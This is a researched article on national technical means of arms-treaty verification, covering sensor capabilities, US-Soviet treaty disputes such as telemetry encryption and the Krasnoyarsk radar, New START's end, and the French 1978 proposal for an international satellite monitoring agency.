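# National technical means: treaty verification by great-power intelligence, from missile treaties to AI

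## What national technical means are and which states had them

National technical means (NTM) are the satellites, radars, listening posts and other remote sensors that a state uses to check for itself whether others are keeping an agreement, without entering their territory. Most are ordinary intelligence equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union built them during the Cold War to count each other's weapons and find targets, and from the 1960s also relied on them to verify compliance with arms treaties. For decades, hardly any other state had much equipment of this kind. Some recent proposals for limiting the most powerful AI systems would rely on the same sort of intelligence, gathered by the United States and China.

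A government that gives something up under an arms agreement wants to know that the other parties have done the same. It can check for itself, accept the findings of a friendly state, or rely on an international agency such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A government's own checks are the most convincing but also the most expensive, and most parties to most treaties have never been able to carry them out.

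The phrase "national technical means" (NTM) dates from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, but NTM were already the only check on the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). None of the Cold War missile and test treaties that used the term defined it, though they defined other terms, such as "new types" of missile, at great length. According to *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the United States reasoned that a full list would expose sensitive systems, and that anything missing from a partial list might lose the treaty's protection against interference. The Soviet Union gave no public reason. The border between NTM and ordinary espionage therefore stayed vague, which suited both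 countries.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what a state is doing, and verification means judging from that and any other available information whether the state is keeping its agreement. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, Woolf (2011) describes a process in which sensors gather data, analysts use the data to assess the other side's forces, and political leaders decide whether the findings amount to a violation. Woolf regards the last step as much more political than technical, because treaty language has gaps and the evidence nearly always does too.

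SIPRI's *Verification*, the opening chapter of the same 1985 book, illustrates the difference between monitoring and verification. The SALT II treaty of 1979 forbade either side to increase the throw-weight of an existing intercontinental missile (roughly, the load it can carry toward its target) by more than 5 percent. Suppose the Soviet Union tests a modified missile. Monitoring means tracking it by radar, recording its radio signals, and estimating the new throw-weight. But the instruments of the day might have established a 5 percent change with only about 50 percent confidence. Verification means deciding whether such uncertain evidence shows a violation. More sensitive instruments help less than one might hope, because a lower threshold for suspicion also produces more false alarms.

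The Foreign Service Journal (2009) explains that when an American president sends a treaty to the Senate, the package must include a verification assessment signed by the secretary of state. Congress will probably also get a separate monitoring assessment from the intelligence agencies.

### What the sensors can and cannot detect

Photographic satellites did more for arms control than any other device. What matters most about their pictures is resolution, which for a digital image usually means the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 50 centimeters per pixel a car is about nine pixels long and a person seen from above is roughly one. Smaller numbers are better. (Analysts who worked with film meant something slightly different, the smallest gap at which two objects still look separate, and that takes about two pixels.)

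Physics limits how much detail a satellite camera can capture. SIPRI's *The technology of verification* calculates the limit for a camera 200 kilometers up with a mirror 2.4 meters wide, the size of the one in the Hubble Space Telescope. Light spreads slightly when it enters an opening, which blurs the image. The blur on the ground is roughly the camera's height times the wavelength of the light, divided by the width of the mirror, or between 4 and 5 centimeters in this case. Turbulence in the air adds another 5 to 10 centimeters, and the satellite's wobble adds about 1. The resulting resolution on a clear day is 10 to 15 centimeters, which SIPRI considered a reasonable guess at what military satellites could achieve in the mid-1980s. That is fine enough to tell one make of car from another but too coarse to read a license plate, which enthusiasts at the time claimed satellites could do.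 A bigger mirror reduces the blur from the optics but not the blur from the air.

Treaty verification often needs much less detail. According to figures SIPRI reproduces from an American reconnaissance handbook, an analyst can detect a missile site at a resolution of 3 meters and identify it in general terms at 1.5 meters. American satellites could already spot Soviet missile silos in 1961. Visibility and coverage are bigger problems than resolution. Clouds and, in the far north, winter darkness block the view, while roofs, soil and good camouflage hide things in any season. A camera working at its sharpest also covers a strip only about 800 meters wide, so somebody must already have a reason to point it there.

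Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and in darkness because they send out their own radio pulses and record the echoes. But radio waves are far longer than light waves, and longer waves produce blurrier images for an antenna of a given size. SIPRI calculates that at a wavelength of 24 centimeters, a satellite would need an antenna almost 6 kilometers across to resolve 10 meters on the ground. Synthetic aperture radar avoids this by combining the echoes that a small antenna collects as it moves along its orbit, which gives the resolution of a very long antenna. Radar images take more skill to interpret than photographs.

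Infrared sensors detect heat. From 200 kilometers, their pictures resolve 10 meters at best, which is enough to find a working reactor by its warm cooling water but not to describe a vehicle. The sensors are most useful for early warning. An infrared satellite 36,000 kilometers up can detect the exhaust of a long-range missile launched almost anywhere in the hemisphere below it, once the missile has climbed above the clouds.

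Signals intelligence covers everything that a state learns by intercepting radio, radar and other electronic emissions. For verifying missile treaties, the most valuable signals were telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. An American Trident missile sent 76,800 numbers a second. Anyone with a suitable receiver and a clear line to the missile can record telemetry. A group at Kettering School in Britain, using fairly cheap equipment, picked up signals from a Soviet Soyuz spacecraft that seemed to show the cosmonauts' heart and breathing rates. Interpreting a missile's many mixed channels is much harder, and encryption can make it impossible. Intercepted conversations help less directly. A large secret program needs many people in many places to talk to each other, and any of their messages could reveal it.

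Seismometers detect underground nuclear tests. Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing the strength of the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with that of the waves that travel through its interior. The surface waves are relatively stronger in an earthquake than in an explosion of similar size. Small explosions are harder to identify. A tester could muffle one by setting it off in a large cavern, or try to hide it in the tremors of a real earthquake, though SIPRI doubted that these methods would help much. The superpowers had a smaller lead in seismology than in any other branch of monitoring. The instruments are affordable, seismologists had always exchanged data across borders, and Sweden could do serious work in the field.

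Finally, some satellites detect nuclear explosions above ground. The United States launched the first of its Vela series in 1963. Their detectors could pick up X-rays from a nuclear explosion in space at enormous distances. Air absorbs the X-rays from an explosion in the atmosphere, but the fireball flashes twice within about a second because the shock wave briefly makes the surrounding air opaque. A light sensor called a bhangmeter can detect these explosions by timing the two peaks, but it cannot detect underground tests.

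### Why so few states had them

The United States first succeeded in August 1960 with Corona, the CIA's satellite program, after 12 attempts that either missed orbit or failed to return film, according to the encyclopedia article *Satellites, Spy*. The Soviet Union followed with its Zenit satellites in 1962, and China recovered its first reconnaissance film from orbit in 1975. About twenty years later, in April 1995, Israel put up its first operational reconnaissance satellite, and France launched Helios 1A that July with Italian and Spanish participation. India followed in 2001, Japan in 2003 and Germany in 2006.

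*When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, an American military study, says there were "only two players" in spy satellites for all but a few years of the Cold War. That slightly understates the Chinese program, but its early satellites made short flights, returned to Earth with their film, and were much less capable than those of the two superpowers.

More than eighty countries have operated a satellite, but Orbital Radar, a website that tracks satellites, counts only twelve countries or blocs that had shown by 2026 that they could launch one. Three countries have far more military satellites than the rest. SlashGear's *Which Country Has The Most Active Military Satellites?* lists 247 for the United States in August 2025, 157 for China and 110 for Russia, followed by 17 for France and 12 for Israel. Those figures include communications and navigation satellites, so they are only a rough guide to which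 states can monitor others from orbit.

A satellite is also only one part of the system. Telemetry antennas and many radars have to be near what they observe, which in practice meant putting them in other countries. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* lists NATO and Warsaw Pact members, Australia, Japan, China and Cuba among the countries that let one superpower or the other use their territory for air bases, listening posts or communications links. The state also has to process what it collects. The US National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, tried in the 1980s to record practically every Soviet radio transmission, and its headquarters in Maryland had about 45,000 square meters of floor space for computers. Analysts need to combine sources because a single one seldom settles whether a violation has happened. A government that buys one satellite gets pictures, but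 it still lacks the telemetry, the intercepts and the years of earlier pictures that analysts need to interpret the new ones.

Equal legal rights did little for states that lacked the means to verify. The Sea-Bed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor and gives every party the same right to observe suspicious activity there, but only the United States and the Soviet Union had the equipment to do so.

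### Who was shown the evidence

Some states without NTM had more access to intelligence than others. Britain had the closest ties to the American system, through a 1946 agreement on sharing signals intelligence that later took in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Other allies got briefings when Washington wanted their support. In October 1962, American envoys took evidence of the Soviet missiles in Cuba to the leaders of Britain, France and West Germany before President Kennedy told the public. Such access was discretionary. SIPRI points out that even a country with a listening post on its own land had no right to what the post collected and received only what the post's owner chose to pass on.

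Neutral and non-aligned states mostly received none of this intelligence, and some resented being left out. Two Egyptian writers cited by SIPRI complained that poorer countries had no control over military reconnaissance of their territory. A superpower could also give the results to a third state, perhaps a hostile neighbor, without asking the country observed. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States both detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test. Angola and Mozambique had far more to fear from a South African bomb than either superpower did, but had no means of detecting such preparations.

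Governments withhold evidence partly for good reason. An adversary can learn from a published photograph how good the camera is, and from a quoted intercept which channel to stop using. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union learned through espionage how much American satellites were picking up, and began encrypting the telemetry from its missile tests. A government may therefore let a suspected violation pass without comment, and SIPRI counts this among the normal responses. American officials did not publicly admit to photographing Soviet territory from space until 1978, and the Soviet Union denied having a military space program (Shumlianskyi 2026, *Russia's Space Reconnaissance Capabilities*). The silence probably helped early on, because it let Moscow tolerate the satellites without public humiliation.

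But a government that wants others to act on a violation has to convince them that it happened, and if it keeps its data secret, it is asking them to accept its conclusion on trust.

The worst case came on September 22, 1979, when a Vela satellite recorded what looked like the double flash of a nuclear explosion somewhere near South Africa or Antarctica. Washington kept the data secret. A panel convened by the president's science adviser concluded that the satellite had probably not detected a nuclear explosion, while a group at the US Naval Research Laboratory concluded that there had been one. Some of the Americans involved accused others of ignoring awkward facts for political reasons. SIPRI points out that no other state could examine the data and reach its own view, but does not try to settle who was right. South Africa's neighbors could reasonably have suspected political motives too.

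Three questions are useful for any attempt at verification: who collects the evidence, who can check it and who decides what follows. An American satellite collected the evidence of the 1979 flash, only Americans with the right clearances could check the data, and the American government decided the official position on whether anything had happened.

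## The American and Soviet missile treaties, 1972 to 2026

The Soviet Union at first regarded spying from orbit as illegal. In 1960 it had shot down an American U-2 aircraft on a flight over its missile sites, and it considered a satellite overhead to be the same kind of trespass. The Americans compared space to the high seas, which are open to every country's ships. They also started work on an anti-satellite weapon, partly to deter Soviet attacks on American satellites. In 1963, the year of the first nuclear test ban, Moscow dropped its objection without explaining why. SIPRI's best guess is that Soviet leaders had realized how much they could learn from satellites about third countries as well as the United States.

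This tolerance stayed unwritten until May 26, 1972, when President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, known together as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty confined each country's defenses against long-range missiles to two small areas. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for those missiles. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the agreement imposed the same three duties. Each country had to use its NTM "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law." It could not interfere with the other's NTM when they were used that way, and it could not deliberately conceal things from them.

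The first duty set a condition for protection. Satellites met it, although neither text mentions them, but a U-2 flight through Soviet airspace would not have. The second duty prohibited jamming, blinding or attacking a satellite. The third had a large exception, because neither country had to change its existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stated for the record that it considered Article V particularly important for the fitting out and berthing of submarines.

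The protection was never complete. A Soviet article on space law argued in 1979 that it was unlawful to use a satellite to gather more intelligence than a treaty needed, though in practice nobody could separate the pictures needed for verification from the rest. The later missile treaties still repeated the clauses, and a recent draft agreement on AI borrows them.

### Limits on things a satellite can count

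The Interim Agreement limited launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. The official American introduction to the agreement, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces, gives 1,054 land-based launchers for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet number was an American estimate. Neither country could start building new silos after July 1, 1972. The ceilings at sea were 710 tubes on 44 submarines for the United States and 950 tubes on 62 submarines for the Soviet Union.

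Launchers were a good unit to count because they are hard to hide. A spare missile can be stored in a warehouse, and its warheads are covered by a nose cone, but building a silo requires digging a large hole. A silo for an American Minuteman missile was about 24 meters deep and 7.6 meters across, and digging it left some 1,100 cubic meters of earth on the surface (Morić and Korda, *Inspections without Inspectors*, 2025). Silos also tend to be built in large groups, far from towns. Submarines are built in a few known shipyards and return to a few known ports.

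The negotiators also used visible features as stand-ins for hidden ones. The United States feared that the Soviet Union would put heavier missiles into old silos, so the two sides agreed not to enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent. They failed to agree on what counted as a heavy missile. The United States announced its own definition, and the Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which exceeded it. SALT II (1979) used a counting rule for another hidden feature. If either country had tested one launcher with an intercontinental missile, all launchers of that type counted, whatever was inside them, so an analyst only had to recognize the type.

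The United States wanted to ban land-based mobile missiles because it doubted that it could verify limits on them. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States withdrew the proposal in the last week of the talks. It declared instead that it would consider any deployment of such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

The Interim Agreement covered land-based missiles only if they could fly farther than the shortest distance between the northwestern Soviet Union and the northeastern United States. This definition matters a good deal for other countries, because a Soviet missile that could reach Bonn, Beijing or Tokyo but not the United States was outside the limits, and the Soviet Union had no duty under the agreement to leave it visible.

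### Telemetry under SALT II

SALT II limited the design of missiles as well as their number. Each country could develop only one new type of intercontinental missile, and existing types could change only slightly in throw-weight, or load. Analysts can learn much more about both from telemetry than from photographs. If the data include the pressure in the engine, for example, an analyst can estimate the thrust. Dividing the thrust by the acceleration gives the missile's mass at that moment, and once the fuel is nearly gone, most of that mass is the load.

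The same data help analysts estimate the missile's accuracy, which SALT II did not limit and no military wants to reveal. The Soviet Union was already encrypting such data when the two countries negotiated the treaty.

As a compromise, a Common Understanding attached to the treaty let each country transmit telemetry however it liked, including in code, but barred it from deliberately denying the other side information when this "impedes verification." The wording also covered other ways of withholding data, such as recording it on a tape aboard the missile and recovering it afterward, or sending it in a weak, narrow beam that only the country's own stations could pick up.

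The Common Understanding did not list the data that verification required, partly because officials in Washington disagreed about encryption. The CIA, which had spent vast sums on satellites to intercept telemetry, wanted a complete ban. Others thought the United States might want to encrypt some of its own tests, and the United States never proposed the ban. The Soviet defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, said in 1979 that his country would not encrypt anything essential to verification. American newspapers later reported that the Soviet Union had encrypted all the telemetry from some tests of a new missile, the SS-25. In January 1984 President Reagan included encryption in a list of alleged Soviet violations.

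The United States took its complaint to the Standing Consultative Commission, a body of American and Soviet delegates that the ABM Treaty had set up. According to SIPRI, the Soviet side reportedly asked which data the United States needed and which of those it thought were encrypted. The Americans were reluctant to answer, since a precise reply would have shown Moscow what they could and could not intercept. This secrecy, which also kept other states from examining American evidence, made it hard for Washington to press its case.

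There were also legal problems. The United States never ratified SALT II, though both countries largely observed it, and the Soviet Union never accepted listening posts in third countries as legitimate NTM, so it saw no duty to avoid interfering with the signals they collected. SIPRI doubted that the encryption was meant to hide a banned missile, because such an obvious breach would have been a clumsy way to conceal another one. That seems right, but the encryption still forced American analysts to rely on less precise evidence about whether the SS-25 was a permitted modification or a second new type.

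Reagan cited telemetry encryption among his reasons for abandoning SALT II in 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The two governments eventually solved the problem by giving each other the data. START I, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, had a telemetry protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published. It required a country that tested a missile to hand over tapes of the telemetry within 50 days.

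### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia. A radar on the edge of a country can warn of an attack, but one deep inland can also track warheads as they come down and help guide interceptors toward them, which makes it useful for the nationwide defense that the treaty banned. Large radars take years to build, so they would probably be the first visible sign of such a defense.

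Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking satellites. An agreed statement of 1972 exempted radars for tracking objects in space from one of the limits on large radars. Satellite pictures could show where the radar was and which way it faced, but they could not prove what it was for. American officials argued that it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and pointed in a poor direction for tracking satellites.

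The complaint went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which had no neutral members and no power to issue rulings. Article XIII of the treaty let each country provide information "on a voluntary basis." A government that was dissatisfied with the answers could keep complaining, respond in kind or leave the treaty with six months' notice. The Soviet Union complained in turn about American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Denmark and Britain, which had sovereignty over those sites, had no seat on the commission.

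The dispute lasted six years. In 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union let a group of American congressmen walk around the unfinished site. The Reagan administration insisted that Moscow dismantle the radar before the two countries could conclude a new strategic arms treaty. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet Union took it down.

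The radar was close to the best case for verification by satellite. It was enormous, the rule concerned its location, and the Americans found it years before it could have worked. Even so, satellite pictures alone did not end the dispute, which lasted until the Soviet leadership decided that the radar was no longer worth the trouble. American officials made the complaint and the Soviet government supplied the remedy. A third country that felt threatened by the radar, or suspected that Washington was exaggerating, could do little except read the two governments' public statements.

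### Inspectors and exchanged data

By the 1980s the two countries wanted limits that satellites could not verify. A photograph of a closed silo does not show whether the missile inside carries one warhead or ten. Crews can drive mobile missiles into a forest between satellite passes.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. For the first time, each country let the other's inspectors visit its missile bases, watch the destruction of missiles and keep a permanent post outside a factory. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made the SS-25, which was still legal but had a part that looked much like a stage of the banned SS-20. American inspectors at the plant's gate could therefore measure vehicles and X-ray missile canisters.

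Many of the missiles were based in other countries, including West Germany, Britain, Italy, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. These governments had to agree to let foreign inspectors in, but they gained no right to inspect anything in the United States or the Soviet Union.

START I extended inspections and detailed data exchanges to intercontinental weapons. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also joined the treaty because Soviet strategic weapons remained on their land. The treaty also made satellites more useful. When the United States scrapped B-52 bombers, it cut them up and left the pieces in the open for Russian satellites to photograph.

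New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had the most developed verification system. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The two governments exchanged complete data every six months and sent each other about 2,000 notifications a year. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year.

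To count warheads, inspectors at a base chose one missile. The hosts exposed its front end, with covers over the reentry vehicles, the cones in which warheads fall back to Earth. The inspectors counted the bumps under the covers and compared the total with the number the hosts had declared for that missile. If the hosts said a bump was not a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

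A visit covered a single missile out of hundreds, and Morić and Korda concede that inspections rarely uncovered violations directly. But a government that falsified its data would have risked the next visit checking a false entry. Mobile missiles remained difficult to inspect. After inspectors named a base, the hosts had an hour before they had to stop movement there, and American inspectors found that Russia could often drive its launchers out in that time.

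### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, but most of its verification had already stopped. The two countries suspended inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In 2023 Russia stopped sending data, and the United States responded by withholding its own. *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that some critics called what remained a "zombie" treaty.

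The last years of New START gave a rough idea of what NTM can do alone. In January 2025 the US State Department reported with "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. But it could not confirm that Russia had kept to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and thought Russia might have gone slightly over it for parts of 2024. Edward Ifft writes in the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026) that NTM still work well for silos, submarines and heavy bombers, but that the ability to monitor deployed warheads is getting worse.

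The expiry also ended New START's ban on interfering with NTM. Both countries can still watch from orbit, but the treaty no longer prohibits either from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding its own missiles. One useful Cold War arrangement survives, and in late 2025 the two countries were still notifying each other of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the central limits for another year. President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), and said he wanted talks that included China. In August 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow and Washington were holding no arms control dialogue. On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no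 steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### Opening silos for satellites

Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Korda, a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, published their proposal three months before the treaty expired. They accept that Russia will not readmit inspectors soon and ask how much satellites could do if governments helped, an approach they call "cooperative technical means." The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and renew the promise of non-interference. The two countries would then expose weapons to each other's satellites on request.

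The inspecting country would choose a silo and give a time window, and the host would open the silo door while a satellite passed over. The host would also open the hatches of submarines in port. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry codes large enough for a satellite to read. To let the inspecting country count warheads, the host would take the cover off a missile's front end and leave the reentry vehicles in view. A satellite could not tell a real warhead from a decoy, but the number of reentry vehicles would set an upper limit on the number of warheads.

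The host might try to load an empty silo between satellite passes. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading one large Russian missile, the SS-18, took about 12 hours and needed cranes and heavy vehicles. A country that images the silo more than once every 12 hours should therefore catch part of the work. Radar satellites could also reveal disturbed ground near warhead stores. One suggestion is to lay metal chains across the access roads, because trucks would shift them and radar images would show the change.

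The reliability of the silo checks would depend on which satellites were used. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters may not reliably show whether an open silo holds a missile. American military satellites have a resolution of 10 centimeters or better, as open-source analysts learned in 2019 when Trump tweeted a classified picture of an Iranian launch site. Morić and Korda think images this sharp could probably show whether a silo holds a missile in good weather, unless the host used a convincing decoy. They admit that the system would at first be less likely than inspections to detect cheating.

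They also suggest that an informal agreement might attract China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, since it would need no ratification and no foreign inspectors on military bases. A country that joined could pick a silo and ask to see inside, which no outsider could do under any of the earlier treaties. But a country with poor satellites would get less from this right than the United States, and states without nuclear weapons would not have it at all.

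Morić and Korda like commercial imagery partly because a government could publish it and accuse a violator without exposing its own secrets. But they consider it a risk for third countries to observe uncovered warheads, so they propose sending the time and place through secure channels and keeping the viewing window short. Both ideas are sensible, but the second would deprive everyone except the treaty parties of the most informative pictures.

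### What other states received

Under all these treaties, other states received conclusions but very little data. The United States published reports on Soviet and later Russian compliance, and for most of New START's life it also released the main totals for both countries twice a year. NATO allies also received briefings, particularly during the INF talks, because American missiles stood on their territory. But Ifft writes that the two governments treated nearly all New START notifications as classified.

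There is a good case that this did not matter much. The world's nuclear stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and treaties that the two powers verified between themselves helped reduce it. Norway and Kenya are safer with fewer warheads, even though neither could count them. The two powers also had strong reasons to watch each other closely. SIPRI could find no case up to 1985 in which either had been caught in a major secret violation for military advantage, and argued that any violation large enough to matter would be very hard to hide. If two hostile governments with the best sensors in the world both say a limit is holding, a third government can reasonably believe them.

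That argument is weaker when the two powers disagree. After Reagan's accusations in 1984, other governments had to choose between an American account based on secret evidence and a Soviet denial. SIPRI thought some of the charges, including those each side made about the other's underground nuclear tests, probably came from poor information or misreading. But the Krasnoyarsk charge turned out to be correct. Governments such as Sweden's or India's had no independent way to tell which accusations were right.

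The argument also assumes that the two powers want the limits that other states need. They left missiles aimed at Europe and Asia out of SALT, and in 2026 they let the last limits lapse. Ifft believes that most countries, including NATO members, would have preferred Washington to accept Putin's offer but had little influence. So two-power monitoring probably did make the world safer while both powers wanted the treaties, but it left other states with no way to continue monitoring without the two powers. Many governments had disliked this dependence since the 1970s, and in 1978 France proposed an international agency with its own satellites.

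## The French proposal for an international satellite agency, 1978 to 1983

President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency (ISMA) on May 25, 1978, at the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament. A few days later, the French Government (1978) submitted a memorandum with the details. The government noted that two countries could observe any place on Earth for as long as they chose, and used these observations to verify their own treaties. France wanted to put such monitoring "at the service of the international community."

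The United States had once supported something similar. *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) traces the first official version of the idea to a 1958 Geneva conference on preventing surprise attacks, where Western governments suggested that a UN disarmament organization could verify arms agreements with satellites that neither superpower controlled. They had in mind a 115-kilogram satellite that could resolve 5 meters from 200 kilometers up. No country had a working spy satellite at the time, but by 1978 the United States had almost two decades of experience with them and much more to lose by sharing.

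France also had a commercial interest in the proposal. It was developing an Earth observation satellite, SPOT, and was the main backer of a European rocket, Ariane. An international agency might have bought both. A group of Canadian scientists who supported ISMA acknowledged this self-interest but thought it acceptable, given what other countries would gain.

### How the agency would have worked

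ISMA would have been a specialized agency of the UN, like the World Health Organization, with its own members, budget and staff. Any UN member could have joined. Its funding would have come from compulsory and voluntary contributions, and from fees paid by states that asked it to monitor a treaty.

ISMA's first task would be to help monitor arms agreements. It would identify treaties in force that satellites could help verify and offer its services to the parties, who would have to accept unanimously. Either the United States or the Soviet Union could therefore have kept ISMA out of SALT by refusing. For future treaties, the agency would draft standard clauses that negotiators could adopt.

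The second task was to investigate particular situations. A state could go to the agency if it had good reason to think that another state was breaking a treaty they both belonged to, or was endangering its security. The agency would need the accused state's consent to investigate. The UN Security Council could also act, under its UN Charter power to investigate any dispute likely to threaten peace. But the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto there, so the procedure would have been little use against either of them or a close ally. The consent rule would also have given governments more protection from ISMA than they had from American and Soviet satellites, which observed countries without their consent.

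France expected the agency to acquire its equipment in three stages:

1. A center would process and interpret images supplied by states that had satellites.
2. The agency would build ground stations to receive data directly from those states' satellites.
3. The agency would have satellites of its own.

The first stage depended on the two countries whose monopoly France wanted to end. ISMA's analysts could have checked the images they received, but the Americans and Soviets would have decided which images to hand over. Either government could have supplied pictures of its rival's violations and withheld pictures of its own or its allies'. Ground stations would have made it harder to withhold individual pictures, but the satellites' owners would still have decided where to point the cameras.

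Spain made much the same criticism in 1979. It considered the first stage far from perfect and thought the agency could be really effective only in the third, when it would also need its own rockets and a launch site. Spain saw Europe, the Soviet Union and the United States as the possible suppliers of rockets.

### What other governments wanted

On December 14, 1978, the General Assembly voted 121 to 0, with 18 abstentions, to study the proposal and ask governments for their views. The United States and the Soviet bloc abstained. China and Britain voted in favor.

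Thirty-eight governments replied, but the Soviet Union did not. The answers appear in the United Nations' *Vérification des accords de désarmement et renforcement de la sécurité internationale* (1979). Only the United States and Cuba opposed the agency. Many of the others wrote a few sentences of support and said they would wait for the study.

Austria made the best case for the smaller states. It complained of the "de facto exclusion of almost all States" from observing strategic nuclear weapons that threatened everyone. The countries that owned these weapons were also the only ones able to check on each other, and Austria thought this was one of the main reasons why other states distrusted them. (Dorn credits the passage to Australia, which did not send a reply.)

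Austria also argued that ISMA could help the superpowers. In a crisis, each would interpret its own secret data while expecting the worst of the other, and might start a war by mistake. An independent agency could provide a second interpretation. The argument is plausible, but the agency would have needed fresh pictures within hours, and a government close to war would have had to trust them over its own.

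The Netherlands pointed out that ISMA could serve treaty parties unable to launch a satellite. Egypt liked the idea of a verification method that would treat all countries alike. Inga Thorsson, the Swedish undersecretary of state for disarmament, said in a 1982 interview that the smaller nations had opposed a superpower monopoly on observation satellites from the beginning. "Satellite information must be shared by the international community," she said.

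George Ignatieff, a Canadian diplomat, sat on the Security Council during the Six-Day War of 1967. He later recalled that its members had to rely on the *New York Times* or send people out by plane, while the Americans and Soviets had up-to-date information about the fighting. He thought ISMA would have spared the council this embarrassment.

The supporters disagreed about who should see the pictures. Romania wanted the agency to give its findings to every government and to the public. Spain wanted rules against members using the information to endanger another country. These aims are hard to combine because a picture of an air base that reassures one neighbor may help another attack it. Portugal wanted the experts to find a way to protect each state's security while respecting every treaty party's right to learn of violations.

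Canada pointed out that the agency would need a large library of earlier images for comparison, and people to maintain it. Canada also thought it might be unrealistic to expect the most advanced countries to reveal everything they knew about satellite monitoring.

### The UN study

The UN Secretary-General appointed a group of government experts chaired by Hubert Bortzmeyer of the French space agency. The other twelve members who wrote the final report came from Argentina, Austria, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Italy, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland, Tunisia, Upper Volta and Yugoslavia. Neither superpower had a member, and the group had to assess spy satellites without official help from the two governments that knew most about them. An American verification specialist from the RAND Corporation helped in a personal capacity.

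The United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979) contains the group's unanimous preliminary conclusions. The group found that the agency would need images at two resolutions. A resolution of 3 to 5 meters would be enough to search large areas and detect big weapon systems. Describing most types of weapon would require about half a meter, which only a few national satellites could provide. Civilian satellites were not yet good enough for detailed work, but the experts expected them to improve.

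The final report was the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981). A table from it, reproduced in Hashimoto's *Verification Systems from Outer Space* (1994), lists the image resolution analysts need for different tasks. They need 4.5 meters to detect an aircraft on the ground, 90 centimeters to identify it, and 15 centimeters to describe it. For vehicles, the figures are 1.5 meters, 30 centimeters and 5 centimeters. The American civilian satellite Landsat had a resolution of 30 meters even in the 1990s, and France's SPOT had a resolution of 10 meters. ISMA could therefore have done little treaty work in its early years without military images.

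Johan Swahn, a Swedish researcher, argued in 1986 that the agency would eventually need satellites at least as good as those of the superpowers. Otherwise it could not confirm or refute an accusation that a superpower had based on its own pictures. But a much weaker camera would have been enough to see something as big as the Krasnoyarsk radar.

The legal findings were more encouraging. The experts concluded that nothing in international law, including space law, prohibited an international organization from monitoring by satellite. Governments would have to create the agency by treaty, and some existing arms agreements might need amendments before the agency could help verify them. The preliminary report had stressed that the agency must be independent, or nobody would regard its analysis as objective.

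The study spends only two pages on costs, which Dorn summarizes in 1980 prices. The processing center would cost about $8 million to set up and $25 million to $30 million a year to run, plus the price of any images it had to buy. Ten ground stations would cost $60 million to $80 million. Developing and launching one satellite would cost $300 million to $400 million, and a system of three about $1 billion. The most expensive option, a satellite that could fly low and maneuver for a close look, would cost $1.5 billion over ten years, including research and all the ground facilities.

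The experts noted that even the full system would cost well under 1 percent of the world's annual arms spending. The comparison is of limited help, because that spending was around $400 billion, and 1 percent of it, about $4 billion, would have been an enormous annual budget for a UN agency.

### The American objections

The United States told the UN in April 1979 that ISMA was "neither feasible nor desirable" in the near future. Its main objections were that the agency would be unable to make decisions, control its data, interpret what it saw or justify its cost.

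The Americans argued that member states would never leave sensitive decisions to the agency's staff. They said that requiring consensus would paralyze the agency, and that many states would refuse to let a majority vote settle questions of national security. They also feared that members would argue over whether a state had broken a treaty, and that these disputes would make the public lose faith in verification.

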